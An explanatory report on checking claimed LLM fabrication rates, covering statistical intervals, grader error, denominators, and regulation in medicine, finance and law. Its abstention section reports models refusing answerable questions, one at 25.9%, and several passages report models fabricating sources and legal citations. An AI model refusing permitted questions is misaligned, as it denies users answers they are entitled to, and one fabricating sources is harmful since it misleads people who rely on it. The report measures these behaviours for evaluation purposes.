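Web search mostly stopped GPT-5.2 from inventing sources on research questions, reducing the share of claims with a bad reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but 51.6% of claims still contained something that the source did not support. These rates don't account for abstention, because a reply that makes no claim isn't counted. They therefore can't show whether a model with fewer hallucinations knew more or attempted fewer answers.

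*LIT-RAGBench* (2026) directly measures needless abstention on questions about supplied documents, though it tests older models. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly abstained on every question whose documents contradicted each other, but it also abstained on 25.9% of answerable questions, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 2.8% for GPT-4.1 mini.

### Whether users will put up with it

A company that sells a chatbot to the public may doubt that its customers want model B, since they might switch to a model that always answers. In the bank's test, model B refuses 180 answerable questions and avoids 44 errors, or about four such refusals for every error avoided. Users notice the refusals but may never learn about the errors they were spared. Training on their ratings could therefore push the model back towards guessing.

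This is a good argument against giving everyone a very cautious model, but a much weaker one against letting each application set its own confidence threshold. Someone who wants ideas for a quiz may be happy with answers that are 50% likely to be right. A pharmacist checking a dose may want 99%, which means treating one error as equal to 99 correct answers. Artificial Analysis similarly advises choosing a model for the particular use rather than by general performance. RLCR is meant to train models to report their confidence reliably, and a model that did so could serve both people.

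The right threshold also depends on what happens after the model abstains. The calculation for the bank gave abstentions no value. If an analyst finds the answer after each abstention, making the abstention worth half a correct answer, model B becomes the better choice once an error does as much harm as about 1.3 correct answers do good. If each abstention instead annoys a customer enough to cancel a fifth of the value of a correct answer, the threshold for choosing model B rises to about 4.4 correct answers per error.

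Developers can make abstentions more useful as well as rarer. *Abstain-R1* trains a model to follow a refusal with a clarification, and both abstention and clarification improved in most domains. If a model replies that a report gives the chief executive's salary but not the bonus, the analyst at least knows which figure to look for elsewhere.

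## What evidence would validate a claimed fabrication rate

A bank that compares models by error rate needs rates it can trust, and very low rates are the hardest to check. Suppose Burchard and Halperin's version of Nova Lite really fabricates answers to only 0.03% of unanswerable questions. A test with 300 such questions would have a 91% chance of finding no fabrications. If the true rate were 0.3%, ten times as high, the same test would still have a 41% chance of finding none.

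### How many errors 0.03% could mean

Burchard and Halperin used a test set of 10,000 examples but don't say how many were unanswerable. On a test of that size, a rate that rounds to 0.03% means at most three fabricated answers.

| Unanswerable questions | Fabricated answers | Exact 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 | 0.006% to 0.09% |
| 6,600 | 2 | 0.004% to 0.11% |
| 3,300 | 1 | 0.001% to 0.17% |

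Statisticians call these exact, or Clopper–Pearson, intervals. For k errors in n questions, the upper limit is the rate p at which k or fewer errors would turn up only 2.5% of the time:

Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n−i) = 0.025

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of n. The lower limit is the true rate that would produce k or more errors 2.5% of the time. So even if all 10,000 questions were unanswerable, the true rate could be about three times the reported one.

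The rounded error rates limit how many of the test questions could have been unanswerable. It can't have been 5,000, or half the test, because one error would then be 0.02% and two would be 0.04%, and neither matches the reported rate. Burchard and Halperin also report 0.17% on the same test for a model trained on fewer examples. With 3,300 unanswerable questions, five errors would be 0.15% and six would be 0.18%, so if the final model made only one error, the number was probably closer to 3,000 or 3,500.

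The error bars that researchers usually report would be misleading here. They span the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n), which for three errors in 10,000 gives a range from −0.004% to 0.064%. For a test with no errors, the range has zero width, which would imply that the model could never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found by simulation that with 100 questions, these 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They consider the formula adequate for tests with thousands of questions, but a rate this close to zero needs far more questions. They prefer the Wilson interval, which is usually narrower than the exact one and runs from 0.010% to 0.088% here.

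### The rule of three

If a model's true fabrication rate is p, its chance of fabricating no answers on n independent questions is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. A tester who finds no fabricated answers can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. To show that a rate is below 0.03%, the tester needs about 10,000 unanswerable questions with no fabricated answers, and more questions if there are any.

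| Rate to rule out | Questions needed with no errors | With one error | With three errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 770 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 7,800 |
| 0.03% | 10,000 | 15,800 | 25,800 |

(These limits put the whole 5% risk of being wrong on the upper side, while the exact intervals above divide it between both sides.)

Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups. If only 500 of a bank's test questions concern pensions and the model makes no errors on them, the upper limit on its pension error rate is 0.6%, however large the rest of the test was. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no side effects doesn't prove a drug harmless, and recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked and how many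 patients they studied. Similarly, a model may have no recorded errors because the test questions were easy or the grader was careless.

The rule requires independent questions, and questions about the same document are not independent. A model that misreads one report may get several questions about it wrong. A common adjustment estimates how many independent questions a test is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

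where m is the number of questions per document and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same document. With 20 questions per document and a correlation of 0.1, a test of 10,000 questions is worth only about 3,400. If it finds no errors, the limit is 0.09% instead of 0.03%. In small tests, Bowyer and colleagues found that even error bars adjusted for such clusters were unreliable.

### What the published result leaves out

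Burchard and Halperin don't say how many answerable questions the tuned model got right, got wrong and declined. They say they also assessed it on complex questions, including some that combine distant parts of a document, but give no results.

They also give no rate for the untuned Nova Lite with the same system prompt, and rates vary too much between models to estimate it from others. On short documents, Roig found that the lowest rates for 35 off-the-shelf models ranged from 1.19% to 78%. The training cut Nova Lite's rate tenfold if it started at 0.3%, but a thousandfold if it started at 30%.

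A third gap is the lack of a test on questions from outside the company's own generator. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of the second need wider error bars because they also depend on which questions the tester happened to draw. The intervals for Nova Lite allow for this, but they apply only to the population of questions the generator produces. More questions from the generator would narrow the intervals but would not show how accurate the model is on a customer's contracts or medical records.

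### Choosing settings on the test questions

Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model, each with a true fabrication rate of 0.1%, and tests them all on the same 10,000 unanswerable questions. Each version should make about ten errors, but some will make fewer by luck. If the errors are independent, the luckiest version will make about 5.5 on average. If the developer publishes that version's result, the reported rate will be about 0.055%, roughly half the true one. The understatement is smaller if the versions tend to fail on the same questions.

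When several models or versions are compared, luck tends to inflate the top score, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated in *SOTA or Luck?* that it adds between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points to the top score on 14 benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, their correction lowered the two leaders' scores from 79.2% to 78.3%. Keeping the questions secret doesn't help, because the inflation comes from luck. The inflation grows with the number of versions a developer tries, and that number may be large. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identifies 27 versions that Meta tested privately on a public ranking before it released Llama 4.

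Burchard and Halperin used separate validation questions to decide how long to train, which is good practice. But they measured at least three versions on the same test set, and they don't say whether those results influenced their other settings. The fall from 3.3% to 0.17% is too large to be due to chance. The further fall to 0.03% could be due to chance, depending on how many unanswerable questions they used, which they don't report. With 10,000, errors would have fallen from 17 to 3, and two equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven only about 0.3% of the time. With 3,000, errors would have fallen from 5 to 1, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time.

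The simplest remedy is to fix all the settings and then run the model once on new questions. According to *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), the only approach previously known to be safe was to collect fresh test data for each new decision. That is expensive in most fields, but Burchard and Halperin have a program that can generate as many questions as they like.

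When questions are scarce, a tester can divide them at random, choose a version using one part and score it on the other, then repeat this with new divisions and average the scores. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) develops a method of this kind for comparing prompts. It weights several good candidates instead of picking one winner, which makes the uncertainty easier to calculate. Choosing and scoring on separate questions is necessary even if the model never trains on the test questions. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that choosing a prompt and reporting its score on the same labelled data is enough to make the score too optimistic. The same applies to the system prompt that tells Nova Lite to answer "Unknown".

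### Separating training from temperature

Burchard and Halperin attribute their low rate to training that pushes token probabilities towards zero or one, and say that a temperature of zero often fails to prevent hallucinations. An experiment could check both claims by varying temperature and training separately, using an untuned Nova Lite, a version fine-tuned only on answerable questions, and a version fine-tuned on both answerable and unanswerable questions. The answerable-only version should get extra answerable examples so that both tuned versions receive the same amount of training.

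All three models would get the same documents, questions and system prompt, and would answer at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. With eight runs of each combination, as in Roig's study, the experiment would take 96 runs. The pattern of fabrication rates would indicate what had reduced them:

| Untuned | Answerable questions only | Both kinds | Likely cause of the low rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | The system prompt |
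| High | Low | Low | Practice at short, extracted answers |
| High | High | Low | The unanswerable examples |

The last pattern seems the most likely, because training only on answerable questions usually teaches a model to answer everything.

Measuring the fabrication rate at different temperatures would test the explanation about probabilities. If training has made "Unknown" almost certain whenever it is the right reply, the rate should barely change between temperatures of 0 and 1. If "Unknown" is only the most likely reply, the rate could be zero at a temperature of 0 and much higher at 1, as in the softmax example of the fine-tuned model. A customer would need to know which is true of the product, since someone could change the temperature later.

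This experiment would need far fewer questions than proving that the rate is below 0.03%. Because every model answers the same questions, the tester can compare two models by counting the questions on which only one of them fabricates. If the untuned model fabricates 5% of the time and the tuned one almost never does, 1,000 unanswerable questions would produce about 50 such cases, nearly all in the tuned model's favour.

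The tester must also check that the temperature setting takes effect. The software company Coveo found a bug in how LangChain AWS, a library that connects applications to Amazon's Bedrock service, handled determinism. Coveo recommends checking the request that reaches the provider and asking the model for a random number several times. At a temperature of zero, the replies should nearly always be the same.

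The server a model runs on can also affect its measured fabrication rate. In Roig's study, Qwen3 235B fabricated answers to 24.0% of unanswerable questions on one server and 21.6% on another with the same type of chip, both at a temperature of zero. DeepSeek V3.1's rate was 14.4% on AMD chips and 6.4% on Nvidia chips. Roig suspects this gap came from different versions of the software running the model. A tester should therefore record the software version and run all the models on the same system.

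Repeated runs also show whether a model fabricates consistently on a few questions or occasionally on many. If a model answers 10,000 unanswerable questions eight times each and fabricates 24 answers, its rate is 0.03% whether it failed on the same three questions every time or on 24 different questions once each. Comparing several replies to the same question could catch the occasional fabrications, but it would miss those the model repeats every time.

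### Near-misses, long documents and real files

Burchard and Halperin publish only one unanswerable question, which asks about the chief executive's bonus. It looks easy because its two-sentence document mentions no executive and nothing resembling a bonus. Their generator may produce much harder questions, but they publish no examples of these.

A real annual report is full of figures that a model could mistake for the one requested. If the question is about the chief executive's bonus this year, the report might give last year's bonus, the finance director's bonus or the maximum the chief executive could earn. A test should include many questions like this and report their results separately.

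Matched pairs make the test even stricter. The tester takes a report that states a bonus figure, makes a copy without that sentence, and asks for the figure in both versions. The correct answer is the figure for the original and "Unknown" for the copy. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so one that always gives a figure or always abstains gets none. The tester also has to check that the figure doesn't appear elsewhere in the copy, such as in a table or a footnote.

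Validating a fabrication rate requires separate results for different document lengths, because a model that usually abstains correctly on short documents can fail on long ones, as GLM 4.6 did in Roig's study. A bank whose files run to 200 pages learns little from a test on two-sentence passages, or even on twenty-page documents.

Finally, the test should include the customer's own files, with their scanned pages, amendments and contradictory figures. AWS's *Amazon Nova 2 Lite*, a guide to a newer model in the same family, recommends that customers assess performance on their own content for each use. At 20 minutes per question, labelling 10,000 unanswerable questions on such files would take 3,300 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work. Labelling 300 would take only 100 hours, and if the model fabricated no answers to them, its rate would probably be below 1%. That can't confirm a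 rate of 0.03%, but if the true rate on real files were 5%, the bank would expect to find 15 fabricated answers.

### Error against coverage

Fine-tuning may reduce fabrication only by making the model abstain more, which an operator could achieve without training by setting a confidence threshold. To check for this, a tester can plot the error rate against coverage, the share of questions answered. The tester releases only the answers above a confidence threshold, records the coverage and the share of released answers that are wrong, and repeats this at many thresholds.

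In the bank's test of 1,000 questions, Model A answered 92%, and 7.1% of its answers were wrong or fabricated. Model B answered 72%, and 2.9% of its answers were wrong or fabricated. Suppose B is a fine-tuned version of A. To check whether training did more than a confidence threshold would, the tester could withhold A's least confident answers until it also answered 72% of the questions. If 2.9% of the remaining answers were wrong or fabricated, training would have achieved no more than the threshold. If 5% were, training would have improved the model's knowledge or its ability to tell good answers from bad ones.

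If training pushed the tuned model's probabilities all the way to one, the operator could no longer rank its answers, and the model would have only a single point on this plot. The tester should also check calibration near the top of the confidence scale, where a bank would set its threshold. By the rule of three, the tester would need about 3,000 answers with 99.9% confidence, all of them correct, to show that such answers are right that often.

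### When the grader makes mistakes

Burchard and Halperin count any reply other than the instructed non-answer as a hallucination, so a simple program can grade the replies. This suits a model trained to reply with exactly one word. But an untuned model may write "The report does not mention a bonus", which is just as good, and a program that looked only for "Unknown" would count it as a fabrication. Comparing the two models would then exaggerate the benefit of training.

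To recognise abstentions in any wording, testers often use a second language model as the grader, and that model makes mistakes of its own. Suppose it catches a share q₁ of fabrications (its sensitivity) and correctly passes a share q₀ of sound replies (its specificity). If the true fabrication rate is θ, the measured rate will be about

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

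*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this 1978 correction for scores from language-model graders. The tester estimates q₀ and q₁ from replies that people have also labelled. The paper also provides confidence intervals that include the uncertainty in those estimates.

The correction works well for ordinary error rates but not for very low ones. If a grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and a model's true fabrication rate is 0.03%, the measured rate would be about 1.03%, nearly all of it from false alarms. The formula recovers 0.03% if the tester knows the specificity exactly. But an estimate of specificity from 1,000 labelled sound replies has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, twenty times the fabrication rate. Reducing that margin to 0.01 points would take nearly four million labelled sound replies.

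Having people read every reply the grader flags would take much less work. Out of 10,000 replies, this grader would flag about 103, and around three of those would be real fabrications. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the unflagged replies, in case the grader misses more fabrications than expected.

A grader may be more accurate on one model's replies than on another's, which also complicates comparisons between models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured this with J, the sum of sensitivity and specificity minus one, which is zero for a useless grader and one for a perfect grader. On biology questions, the grader Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's. Fiedler also shows that applying the same correction for grader error to both models can lead to a confident conclusion that the worse model is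 better. Comparing terse replies from a tuned Nova Lite with longer ones from the untuned version would therefore require human labels for both sets of replies.

### How the denominator changes the headline

Even without grading mistakes, the same results can produce very different reported fabrication rates. In the bank's test, Model B gave 700 correct answers, 20 wrong answers to answerable questions and one fabricated answer to an unanswerable question. It abstained on the other 279 questions.

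| Errors counted | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 fabricated answer | 1,000 questions | 0.1% |
| 1 fabricated answer | 721 answers given | 0.14% |
| 1 fabricated answer | 100 unanswerable questions | 1% |
| 21 errors of both kinds | 1,000 questions | 2.1% |
| 21 errors of both kinds | 721 answers given | 2.9% |
| 21 errors of both kinds | 300 questions not answered correctly | 7% |

Every row is a correct calculation, and a vendor could call any of these figures a hallucination rate. Burchard and Halperin divide by the number of unanswerable questions, which is stricter than dividing by all questions and gives a higher headline rate. But their rate leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions, which account for 20 of model B's 21 errors.

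For long answers, the rate also depends on whether claims or sentences are counted. Harvey's *BigLaw Bench* (2024) reported that the company's legal assistant hallucinated in about one in 500 claims, but the method it describes divides the number of sentences containing a hallucinated claim by the total number of sentences. If every sentence contained two claims, and each sentence with a hallucination contained only one hallucinated claim, the rate per claim would be one in 1,000.

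The rate per answer would be much higher than the rate per sentence. If the assistant wrote 100 answers of 50 sentences each, and ten answers had one hallucinated sentence each, the rate would be 0.2% per sentence but 10% per answer. Harvey noted that its assistant had a lower rate than general-purpose models despite writing longer answers. Longer answers give a model more chances to make errors, but they can also lower the rate per sentence, because every extra correct sentence increases the denominator.

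Harvey's test was careful in other ways, since people reviewed all the grading model's judgements. It counted only claims that a source could disprove and left out errors of understanding and reasoning. The models it tested are now old, so its figures are useful mainly as an illustration.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, counted whole answers instead. They tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 questions and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers. They also counted an answer as hallucinated if it cited a source that did not support it. These results aren't directly comparable with Harvey's because the products, questions and definitions differ.

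Magesh and colleagues reported incomplete answers, including refusals, separately, so the hallucination rate can also be calculated without them. One Thomson Reuters tool, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. It hallucinated on at least 17% of all questions, or more than two in five once incomplete answers are excluded.

### Ranking the evidence

According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), consistent practices for testing AI systems "are only beginning to emerge". A buyer can still rank the available evidence, from weakest to strongest:

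1. A vendor's headline rate from its own test. The 0.03% for Nova Lite belongs here. It is a reason to test the product, but the vendor wrote the questions and chose which results to publish.

2. A vendor's full results on new questions. These would include the number of each kind of question, the outcomes for answerable ones, the untuned model's results and the exact prompt and temperature. With the questions and replies as well, outsiders could check the grading.

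3. A customer's test on its own files. It may be too small to confirm a very low rate, but it uses the documents and questions that matter to that customer. The customer should choose the questions without the vendor's help and keep some of them back for later versions.

4. A sealed test by an outside body, which keeps the questions secret and publishes the results whatever they are. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which began in July 2026, tests models on hidden data in this way, but its first three tasks involve analysing images. Participation is voluntary, and in voluntary tests vendors can avoid bad publicity by leaving. In Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report*, which compared legal tools with lawyers, LexisNexis withdrew its product from the sections published.

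5. Replication by independent researchers who write their own questions and use a different method. They should publish their plan before seeing any results, as Magesh and colleagues did, so that they can't choose the most striking analysis afterwards. If several teams find similarly low rates on different documents, a flaw in one test is unlikely to explain them all.

6. Independent replication followed by monitoring in use. NIST's ARIA programme combines tests of the model with deliberate attempts to break it and trials with human users, as GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes. Monitoring can also detect a change in the documents, the users or the model itself. Reviewers should check a random sample of replies, including abstentions, because users report only the errors they notice. If one question in ten is unanswerable, reviewers would have to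 check about 3,000 replies without finding a fabricated answer to show that the rate is below 1%.

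## What medicine, finance and law require of such evidence

The main rules on AI in medicine, finance and law set no maximum fabrication rate and prescribe no test for measuring one. They make somebody responsible for showing that a model is accurate enough for a particular use, and they mostly leave the choice of evidence to that person. This was the position in December 2026:

| Rule | Who must show accuracy | To whom | What it asks for | Monitoring in use |
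|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 (not yet in application) | The system's provider | Customers and authorities | A declared level of accuracy and how it was measured | Required |
| US draft guidance on AI in drug submissions | The company making the submission | The drug regulator | Tests that fit the use and its risk | Recommended, according to risk |
| US guidance on banks' models | The bank | Its examiners | Nothing specific for generative AI | Nothing specific for generative AI |
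| UK principles on banks' models | The bank | Its board and supervisor | Validation of the bank's own use | Expected |
| Lawyers' professional duties | The lawyer | The client and the court | Checks that suit the tool and the task | Part of checking each piece of work |

### Accuracy under the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their life. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must state the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for customers. Other articles require the provider to test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen beforehand, document the results for the authorities, and keep collecting performance data after the system goes on sale.

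The Act doesn't define an appropriate level, and Article 15 doesn't mention fabricated answers. A provider might declare only how often its model answers answerable questions correctly. If it did declare a hallucination rate, the figure would depend heavily on the denominator. In the earlier bank example, model B's test results could produce any figure from 0.1% to 7%. The Act directs the European Commission to encourage common benchmarks and measurement methods, which may eventually make such figures easier to compare.

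Providers don't have to comply with Article 15 yet. It would have applied to many systems from August 2026, but the EU postponed it through amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists Article 15 among the obligations that the original proposal would delay. The amendments are now in force, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products. Verdantix's *The EU AI Act Omnibus* gives medical devices as an example.

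Whether Article 15 covers a model depends on its use. A system that evaluates people's creditworthiness is high-risk (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026), and so is one that helps a court research the law. But the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include looking up a chief executive's bonus in an annual report or doing a law firm's research for a client. A vendor could sell a model for those purposes without meeting Article 15. If a bank then used the same model to score loan applicants, the bank could take on the provider's duties.

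### Drug submissions and the context of use

In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI that supports decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of a drug. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), the guidance centers on a seven-step process for establishing that a model's output is credible in a specific "context of use".

The company first states the question it wants to answer and the model's role in answering it. It then assesses the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. It plans tests that match this risk, runs them, documents the results and decides whether the model is good enough. If it isn't, the company can collect other evidence so that the decision relies less on the model.

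Suppose a language model reads patients' notes to count liver injuries in a drug trial. Each group has 1,000 patients, and the true counts are 20 injuries with the drug and 10 without it. If the model finds every real injury but also reports an injury in 1% of the notes that mention none, it adds about ten false cases to each group. The counts become 30 and 20, so the drug appears to raise the risk by half when it actually doubles it. The same error rate would matter much less if the model only selected notes for a doctor to read.

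The framework is not binding. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026), last updated in October, describes it as a draft that is not for implementation and says companies may use other approaches. A separate IntuitionLabs guide explains that continued monitoring should match the model's risk, and that a change in the patients or in how people use the model can require a new assessment.

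The draft also covers only part of medicine. *AI in drug development* (Craven, 2025) says it would apply when AI produces information that leads to a regulatory decision about a product. A hospital that buys software to summarise its patients' records is not seeking such a decision, so the draft would not cover it. When Texas objected to the hallucination rate advertised for such software, it relied on consumer law.

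### The Pieces Technologies settlement

Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sells software that summarises patients' records and drafts clinical notes. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* reports that at least four Texas hospitals received it. According to Healthcare Dive, Pieces advertised a rate below 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and below one in 100,000 for "severe" ones. These rates are the same, so a hospital could not tell from the figures alone how a critical hallucination differed from a severe one.

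Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton alleged that the advertised accuracy was "likely inaccurate". His office argued that the claims may have violated the Deceptive Trade Practices Act, the state's consumer protection law, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. The office announced a settlement on 18 September 2024 in a press release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*.

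The settlement is an assurance of voluntary compliance, a formal promise to the state, and Pieces paid no money under it. When Pieces advertises an accuracy figure, it must clearly disclose what the figure means and how the company calculated it. Kelley Drye adds that Pieces can instead have an outside auditor substantiate the claim. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces must also tell customers how to use its products and how those products could cause harm. The agreement lasts five years, but Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that the state can rescind it on request after one year.

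Pieces denied any wrongdoing and maintained that its hallucination rate was accurate. It also complained that the press release misrepresented the agreement. The settlement ended the investigation without a court ruling on the rate, so it doesn't establish which side was right.

The settlement also required less evidence than would be needed to support the advertised rate. Pieces could keep advertising a figure if it explained the figure, without having an auditor confirm it. By the rule of three, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to show that the rate was below one in 100,000. At five minutes per summary, that would take 25,000 hours.

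The terms bind only Pieces, but other vendors' customers could ask for the same disclosures. Burchard and Halperin would meet the first part because they define their rate, but would do less well on the calculation because they omit the number of unanswerable questions.

Two later federal cases concerned whether a company had evidence that its product worked for the advertised use. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", had never tested whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, and the FTC made the order final in early 2025. That April, the FTC announced a case against Workado, which advertised 98% accuracy for software that detects AI-written text. The FTC alleged that the model worked well only on academic writing, and that an independent test on general content had found it 53% accurate. Neither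 case was about fabricated answers, but a vendor's accuracy figure could mislead a bank in the same way if the bank's contracts are very different from the vendor's test documents.

### What bank supervisors ask for

On 17 April 2026, three federal regulators replaced the 2011 guidance that American banks had followed to validate their models. Under the new version, which the Federal Reserve issued as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), banks should match their checks to the risk each model poses. According to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, the guidance covers validation, monitoring and vendors' products. But it excludes generative AI as too new and fast-changing. It also sets no enforceable standards, and banks won't face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it.

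Burchard and Halperin call their questions "non-generative", but a fine-tuned generative model answers them, so the model presumably falls outside this guidance. The regulators said in April that they would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative systems.

Tolomia (2026), citing a Reuters report, writes that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now raise AI in every routine examination, mainly to find out what banks are doing. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have a set of questions and risk tiers from their umbrella group.

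In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for reviewing "Super Intelligence", its new term for AI. The framework suggests judging a system by what could go wrong, regardless of how advanced the technology is. For example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. A fabricated figure in a loan agreement would be such an event, and a good average could easily hide it. Morrison Foerster also stresses that the framework creates no new requirements for banks.

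The UK's approach is more demanding. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) apply to models that inform business decisions, whatever the technology and whoever built them. They cover banks, building societies and some investment firms with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The US guidance defines a model as producing quantitative estimates, while the UK definition also includes qualitative output, which would cover a reply such as "Unknown".

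Under these principles, a bank can't rely on a vendor's rate alone. The PRA expects the bank to confirm that the vendor validated the model to the bank's standards, to validate its own use of the product, and to keep monitoring the product using the bank's own outcomes. The board must also set thresholds for acceptable performance and a tolerance for errors.

A firm can convert the number of fabricated answers it will tolerate into a maximum fabrication rate for the model. Suppose a bank's staff ask 20,000 unanswerable questions a year, and the board will accept at most ten fabricated answers reaching clients. If nobody reviews the replies, the model's rate must be no higher than 0.05%, and showing this would take about 6,000 test questions without an error. If reviewers catch 90% of the fabrications, the model's rate can be as high as 0.5%, and about 600 test questions without an error would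 be enough. But the bank would also have to test its reviewers, who may stop looking carefully if nearly every reply they see is correct.

The PRA's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025) raises two problems directly relevant to the Nova Lite result. Companies often test models on clean data and then use them on messy data, so the tests overstate how well the models will perform in use. Splitting one dataset into training and test portions may also fail to reveal that a model generalises poorly, because both portions come from the same sample. Burchard and Halperin's training and test questions have this second weakness if the same program generated both.

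The PRA also doubts that checking a model every six months is enough if the model can change between checks. It suggests that banks decide in advance what drop in performance would trigger a new validation, and keep a fallback model ready. A bank that rents a language model needs such a plan because the provider may update the model at any time.

Another UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (October 2026). According to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), they are meant to help firms apply existing rules to AI. Rundle argues in *AI exposes senior management accountability gap* (2026) that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects.

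### Lawyers' duty to check

A lawyer who files a false citation is responsible for it, whatever the software's average error rate. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted and then defended cases that ChatGPT had invented. England's High Court considered two similar matters together in *Ayinde* (2025). In one, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The court warned that lawyers who submit false material could face contempt proceedings.

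The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) sets out how the usual duties of competence, supervision and honesty towards the court apply to generative AI. It is advisory, and the amount of checking it calls for depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who wants summaries of many long contracts could first check the tool's summaries of a smaller set against their own reading of those contracts. If those summaries were accurate, the lawyer wouldn't necessarily have to read the rest.

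Testing a model on a lawyer's own files may not prove much if the sample is small. If the lawyer checks the model's answers for 60 of 1,000 contracts and finds no errors, the error rate could still be nearly 5%, which would mean mistakes in dozens of the others. That rate might be acceptable for deciding which contracts to read first, but not for telling a client that none of them contains a particular clause.

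Lawyers had good reason to check the answers they got from legal research tools, even when the vendor specialised in law. In tests run in 2024, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers. Those figures are now out of date, but one example from the study is still useful. Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The case was real, so a program that only checked whether citations existed would have accepted the answer.

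LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. A link to a real case doesn't guarantee that the case is still good law or supports the answer, but a customer could easily have taken the advertisement as a promise about the answers.

Newer general-purpose models still have this problem. On the legal questions in HalluHard, Fan and colleagues found that about a third of the checked claims from late-2025 models lacked proper support, even with web search. This doesn't show whether legal products have improved since the Stanford study by Magesh and colleagues, because HalluHard counts claims in deliberately difficult conversations, while the Stanford study counted whole answers from specialised tools.

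### Repeatable answers can still be wrong

Auditors like systems that give the same reply each time, because they can reproduce a disputed answer by asking the question again. Burchard and Halperin's description of their model's output as deterministic will therefore appeal to regulated companies.

Asking a question again tests only whether the model gives the same answer. Suppose an auditor asks three models the same 1,000 unanswerable questions twice. The first model always abstains. The second fabricates the same answers to the same 50 questions both times. The third fabricates answers on a random 5% of attempts.

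| Model | Fabrication rate | Questions with matching replies |
|---|---|---|
| Always abstains | 0% | 100% |
| Repeats the same fabrications | 5% | 100% |
| Fabricates at random | 5% | About 90% |

The auditor would be right to worry about the third model. When two replies to an unanswerable question differ in substance, at least one must be fabricated. If this happens on 95 of the 1,000 questions, at least 95 of the 2,000 replies (4.75%) are fabricated. But matching replies set no upper limit on the fabrication rate, and the auditor can't tell the first two models apart without checking the documents.

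Repeatability makes errors easier to investigate. Once someone finds a fabricated bonus, engineers can reproduce it, change the prompt or the model, and see whether it disappears. To make this possible, a bank has to keep the document, the exact prompt, and the model's version and settings. To establish that an answer was correct, the bank also needs the supporting passage.

### One general rate or a test for each use

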